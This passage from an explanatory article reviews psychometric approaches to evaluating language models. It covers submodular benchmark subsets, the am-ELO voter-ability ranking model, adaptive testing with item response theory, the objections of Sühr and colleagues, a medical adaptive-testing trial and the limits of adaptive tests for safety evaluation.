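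The researchers proved that their approximation of the problem is submodular, meaning that a new item can add less as the subset grows. A greedy algorithm can therefore build the subset by adding the most helpful item each time, as in BECAT, the 2023 method for students. The theory of greedy selection fits better here than in BECAT because the objective doesn't change with the test-taker's answers. Zhuang and colleagues also give guarantees that limit the bias of the estimated score and cover how well the subset carries over to other models.

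In experiments on 11 benchmarks, the method estimated scores accurately with at most 30% of the items. This result is more impressive for small benchmarks, where careful selection has more room to improve on random sampling. Thirty per cent of 14,000 items is 4,200, and a random sample of that size would normally put a model's score within about 1.3 percentage points of its score on the full benchmark. On a benchmark of 500 items, the score from a random 30% could easily be off by six points.

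Random sampling is a strong baseline. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data*, found that a random sample combined with a regression model beat most existing methods, and *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that random subsets already tend to have low error. A guarantee on bias may still be useful even where the average gain is small, because a random draw can occasionally produce a poor subset.

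### Steadier rankings from votes

Some evaluations have no answer key. In an arena such as Chatbot Arena, two models reply to the same prompt and a person votes for the better reply. Many arenas turn the votes into a ranking with the Elo system, which comes from chess. Each vote transfers points from the losing model to the winning one, and more surprising results transfer more points.

The outcome depends on the order of the votes. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 points, and each vote can transfer at most 32 points, a common setting in chess. A wins the first vote and moves to 1,016, leaving B at 984. B wins the second and gains 17.5 points, slightly more than A gained, because B was the lower-rated model. B finishes at 1,001.5 and A at 998.5, although each won once. If the votes had come in the opposite order, A would be ahead. Giving recent games more influence makes sense for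 chess players, whose strength changes over time, but a fixed language model doesn't improve between votes.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, made two changes. (Zhuang is third author of the paper.) They fit all the ratings at once by maximum likelihood, so the order of the votes no longer matters. They also estimate how reliable each voter is. In their model, the probability that voter k prefers model i to model j is

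P = 1 / (1 + e^(−θₖ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))),

where the R's are the models' ratings and θₖ is the voter's ability. Ordinary Elo uses the same constant for everyone in place of θₖ. The formula has the shape of an IRT curve without guessing, and θₖ does the job of an item's discrimination. A voter with a high θₖ nearly always prefers the higher-rated model. One with θₖ near zero votes almost at random, and one with a negative θₖ tends to prefer the worse model.

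As a result, the same votes now fit a ranking and its exact reverse equally well, because reversing the sign of every rating and every voter's ability leaves all the probabilities unchanged. When the researchers ran the method from five random starting points without correcting for this, two runs gave one order and three gave the opposite. They solved the problem by requiring the voters' abilities to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most people vote responsibly.

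To test the method against bad voters, the researchers altered the votes of some participants, always fewer than half. Turning all of these participants' votes into ties hardly disturbed any method. Under the other alterations, am-ELO cut the inconsistency in the rankings to 30% of its level under ordinary Elo. It also identified the altered voters with about 90% accuracy, but these voters were unusually easy to detect. Even in the "random" condition, a vote for A always became a tie or a vote for B, so these voters were working against the ranking. Someone who really clicked at random would have an ability near zero and be harder to distinguish from an honest voter with weak opinions.

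am-ELO predicted real votes only slightly better than ordinary Elo. The data came from 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, but Liu and colleagues kept only voters with at least 50 votes, because they couldn't reliably judge people with fewer. That left 42 people and 4,321 votes on 20 models. The AUC was 75.8% for am-ELO and 74.9% for ordinary Elo, each plus or minus about 0.7 points. Fitting the ratings all at once without modelling the voters gave 75.0%, so most of the improvement came from modelling the voters' abilities. Those abilities measure agreement with the overall ranking, so a thoughtful person with unusual tastes would also get a low score. The researchers acknowledge that a single number captures only part of what makes a good judge.

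Voters' time is also limited, but many arenas pair models at random. *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, a 2026 paper with Zhuang as third author, instead uses Fisher information to choose which two models people should compare next, much as an adaptive test chooses its next item.

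## The argument for testing AI as people are tested, and the objections

Between 2023 and 2025, Zhuang's group became more confident, then less confident, that adaptive testing would become standard in AI evaluation. In *Efficiently Measuring the Cognitive Ability of LLMs*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote that it had the potential to become a new norm. In a 2024 revision, they predicted that it would be the norm. By then Zachary Pardos of the University of California, Berkeley, had joined as a co-author, along with Patrick Kyllonen and Jiyun Zu of the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE. In the version that the ICML conference published as a position paper in July 2025, the group wrote only that psychometrics "could be a powerful solution" to the problems of AI evaluation.

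The position paper's argument has four premises:

1. Benchmarks are expensive to run, and they contain faulty and leaked items.
2. Some items reveal far more about a model than others.
3. A model's answers reflect a stable underlying ability.
4. AI models are similar enough for items calibrated on some of them to measure others.

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should estimate each model's ability with an adaptive test instead of counting its right answers on a fixed one.

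### Cost, faulty items and leaks

Large benchmarks are expensive to run. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, calculates that a suite of 200 tasks takes a million model calls if each task has 1,000 items and the model attempts each item five times. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, say one run of a large medical benchmark can cost over $1,000.

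Zhuang and colleagues use a reading-comprehension question that Rodriguez and co-workers examined in 2021 to show how psychometrics can expose a faulty item. The question's discrimination was negative, meaning that stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to get it right. This was because the benchmark had the wrong answer on file, an error that a percentage score would have hidden.

A negative discrimination doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong, though. One mathematics item in the 2023 preprint has a discrimination of −2.753. It asks for the perpendicular bisector of the line between (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the answer on file, 4x − 2y = 5, is correct. The negative value may come from a lack of data, since the mathematics records held fewer than two answers per student on average. To estimate an item's discrimination, researchers need to know the ability of the students who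 got it right, which is hard to judge from one other answer per student.

Adaptive selection can make such an item more of a problem. Fisher information depends on the square of the discrimination, so a negative value counts the same as a positive one. If guessing plays no part, the bisector item would look more than seven times as informative as an equally well-matched item with a discrimination of 1. The computer would tend to select it, and a correct answer would lower the model's estimated ability. Designers therefore have to find and remove bad items before the test begins.

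To detect leaked test questions, Zhuang and colleagues suggest borrowing a check from human exams that flags any test-taker who does well on hard items but badly on easy ones. Language models often do this without any leak, as the group's own example of comparing 9.12 and 9.9 illustrates. Zheng and colleagues also warn that a model may succeed on complex medical questions and miss basic ones. The check could therefore raise many false alarms.

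Zhuang and colleagues also argue that adaptive testing limits further leaks, because each model receives only part of the benchmark. This helps less after many models have been tested, since together they may have received most of the questions. Keeping the question bank secret is a stronger protection, and Zheng and colleagues did this in their medical trial.

### Informative items and representative ones

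Zhuang and colleagues point out that two models scoring 88% and 89% may be further apart in ability than they look, because easy items that both get right can obscure how much better the second model is on hard ones. Choosing informative items helps. Rodriguez and co-workers needed only 50 items from a benchmark of nearly 1,000 to reach a Kendall correlation of 0.9 with the full ranking, meaning about 95% of pairs of models came out in the same order.

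But the most informative items may not represent the full benchmark. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about adaptively chosen subsets in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, their review of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation. Suppose a benchmark covers law and chemistry, and its law items have higher discrimination. A test that selects items by Fisher information will tend to choose law items, so a model that is poor at chemistry may score too high. Designers can set a quota for each topic, but the score will be somewhat less precise.

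### One ability or several

The law and chemistry example would matter less if a single ability explained a model's answers to both. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compared tests that assume one ability with tests that allow several. It studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The researchers calibrated the questions on 287 runs from a four-week period and tested each method on 287 later runs. The table shows the average error in the estimated benchmark score, in percentage points.

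| Questions used | Random sample | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Adaptive testing that measured a single ability did worse than random sampling at every length up to 75 questions. At 50 questions, its average error was 6.5 points, against 4.4 for a random sample. The version that measured several abilities beat random sampling at every length. The single-ability result counts against the simplest form of the proposal, but Zhuang and colleagues say that evaluators can choose models that measure several skills when needed.

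She and Lin nevertheless deployed the fixed subset, which takes questions evenly from across the range of difficulty. The company's evaluation system runs questions in parallel, which an adaptive test can't do. Developers also wanted to see which answers had changed between two versions of the agent, which requires giving both versions the same questions. They chose convenience over the most accurate method, which is probably common when runs are frequent and an error of a point or so is tolerable.

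### Whether models are alike enough

Calibration on earlier models is useful only if the same items are hard for later models. Zhuang and colleagues expect this because most language models share an architecture (the Transformer), are trained to predict the next piece of text and may be trained on overlapping data. They cite Ye and co-workers, who used records of past experiments to predict results for new combinations of model family, size and task. The predictions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the results.

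Zhuang and colleagues infer from this that one could predict how a new model with 1,600 billion parameters would do on a task it had never been given. That is a big step, because a method can be very accurate on combinations of model and task that resemble past ones and still fail on very different ones.

Results from She and Lin support a more modest version of the premise. They applied the fixed subset they had calibrated on one agent, unchanged, to 299 runs from five other agent families. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, against 1.86 for random sampling. Difficulty therefore carried over fairly well between systems tested on the same benchmark, though the gains varied by family.

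There is less evidence on models much stronger than the calibration group, which Ling and colleagues list as an open challenge. Newer models may show different patterns of answers, and when they are much better than their predecessors, random sampling can remain competitive with methods that rely on old results. This is a problem for adaptive testing because the newest models are usually the ones people most want to measure.

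### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to treating a model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

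They argue that the numbers linking answers to the trait may be wrong for a language model, because a test's designers choose and calibrate its items on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the model isn't a member of it. They also argue that the trait itself may not carry over. Psychologists developed their account of personality by studying how people think, feel and behave, and language models may differ from one another in quite different ways.

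A score in the human range is weak evidence against this. On a common personality test with answers from 1 to 5, average human scores run from 2.89 to 3.66. Many such tests reverse the scoring of some items, so that agreeing with them gives a low score. A model that answers 4 to everything would score 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, its average would be 3, which is within the human range even though its answers did not depend on the questions.

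Sühr and colleagues want researchers to check for measurement invariance. A test has this property if, among test-takers with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers doesn't depend on which group they belong to. In IRT, this means that a student and a model of equal ability have the same chance of answering each item correctly. Researchers can test this by calibrating the items separately on each group and comparing the results.

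This objection applies to the 2023 test on the students' scale, and Zhuang and colleagues have since conceded its main point. GPT-4 tied with the top half of students in mathematics on those items, but that doesn't show that it had the same mathematical ability as they did.

The objection is weaker for items calibrated on other models, because the calibration group is then at least the right kind of test-taker. But Sühr and colleagues doubt that even models form a single population. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many derived from the same few originals, and it is unclear what a representative sample of them would be. They also note that the MMLU benchmark has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Further training on law could raise a model's average score, and it would be absurd to call that a gain in general intelligence.

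Calling the result an "ability" is also questionable. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which could reflect a common ability, but Sühr and colleagues point out that it could also reflect model size and the amount of training data. They accept benchmarks as a way of ranking models but object to how people interpret the scores, so an evaluator who only wants a cheap ranking can use IRT without settling whether the score measures an ability.

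Zhuang and colleagues allow that this objection may be right. They say further research must determine whether psychometric principles fully apply to AI or whether a new discipline, such as "Machine Psychometrics", is needed. This is quite a large concession in a paper titled "AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans", but they maintain that complex AI systems need finer-grained evaluation either way.

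A separate team led by Microsoft Research Asia made a similar proposal in October 2023, which *Communications of the ACM* published in May 2026. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, which Zhuang and colleagues cite, Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest first identifying the underlying traits that explain performance across many tasks, then building tests to measure them. They hope to predict how a system will do on tasks nobody has tried. Zhuang's group mostly starts from an existing benchmark and tries to learn more from fewer of its items. The Microsoft-led approach is closer to what Sühr and colleagues want because it starts by deciding what to measure, but the team still has to show that any trait they identify exists in machines.

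### A medical trial

Zheng and colleagues used an item bank calibrated on people but interpreted the scores more cautiously. The 2,815 multiple-choice items come from a Chinese national test for medical undergraduates and were calibrated on more than 40,000 students. They treat a model's θ as an index of its performance on this bank and don't claim that it measures a human-like trait. They checked that one dominant factor explained the students' answers, but didn't check this for the models.

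In a simulation, an adaptive test needed 58 items on average to reach a reliability of 0.90, while random selection needed 89, so adaptation saved about a third of the items. The saving compared with the full bank is much larger, but it comes mostly from accepting a less precise score, since even 89 random items are only 3% of the bank.

Zheng and colleagues then tested 38 real language models, which needed 37 items on average. Testing time fell from nearly seven hours per model to about eight minutes, and the adaptive scores correlated at 0.988 with scores from the full bank. For 34 of the models, the adaptive scores also correlated at about 0.83 with marks on 141 open-ended medical questions, so they reflect more than skill at multiple choice.

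Zheng and colleagues report that the adaptive test put all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. This agreement looks too good, because in 20 of the 37 neighbouring pairs the full-bank scores were no more than 0.05 apart. If each adaptive score has an independent standard error of about 0.3, the chance of putting two models 0.05 apart in the right order is only about 55%, so several pairs should have swapped places.

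The trial also shows that testing takes more items when models are too strong for the bank. The hardest item had a difficulty of 1.44, while the three strongest models had full-bank abilities above 2.1. They needed 69 to 73 items each, compared with 23 for some models near the student average. For a model with an ability of 2.25, a typical item in this bank gives only about a third as much information as a well-matched one. Stronger models would need even longer tests unless examiners added harder items.

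### Safety tests and Zhuang's views on safety

Adaptive testing may be least suited to safety tests. Pilditch, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a calibrated item bank may not exist for a new benchmark, or for safety-critical tasks where evaluators need to cover everything. An adaptive test will also usually skip an item that a model solves 1% of the time, because such an item gives about a twenty-fifth as much Fisher information as one the model solves half the time. If the item tests a dangerous capability, the rare success may be what evaluators are looking for.

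Pilditch's alternative keeps every item eligible and reduces repeated attempts by stopping once the estimates are precise enough. In nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten planned attempts per item, it cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% and changed the scores very little. The method stops less readily when measured performance falls below 1%. Performance was not that low in any of the nine settings, and Pilditch validated this safeguard separately.

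Zheng and colleagues say that their test does not certify that a model is safe. They suggest adding a set of basic safety questions that every model must pass, whatever its ability.

Zhuang and colleagues discuss safety mainly as a reason to evaluate AI well. They warn that poor evaluation can lead people to deploy a system where it is unsuitable, and hope that better methods will make deployment more accountable in healthcare, education and law. They also caution against using human testing methods in ways that reinforce biases or misrepresent what AI can do.

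Zhuang and colleagues consider it equally critical to measure ethics, bias, security and robustness, and suggest borrowing methods from psychology. One method is to ask a model how strongly it agrees with a statement, such as that it takes pride in becoming more helpful to users. The objection from Sühr and colleagues is strongest here. They cite work by Jung and co-workers, who found that human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality did not transfer to language models, because the scores were a poor guide to how the models behaved in related tasks.

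Another suggestion, conjoint analysis, is easier to defend. Evaluators ask the model to choose between job candidates who differ in experience, gender and ethnicity, and work out from many choices how much weight each attribute carries. The result describes how the model chooses, whether or not the model has anything like an attitude.
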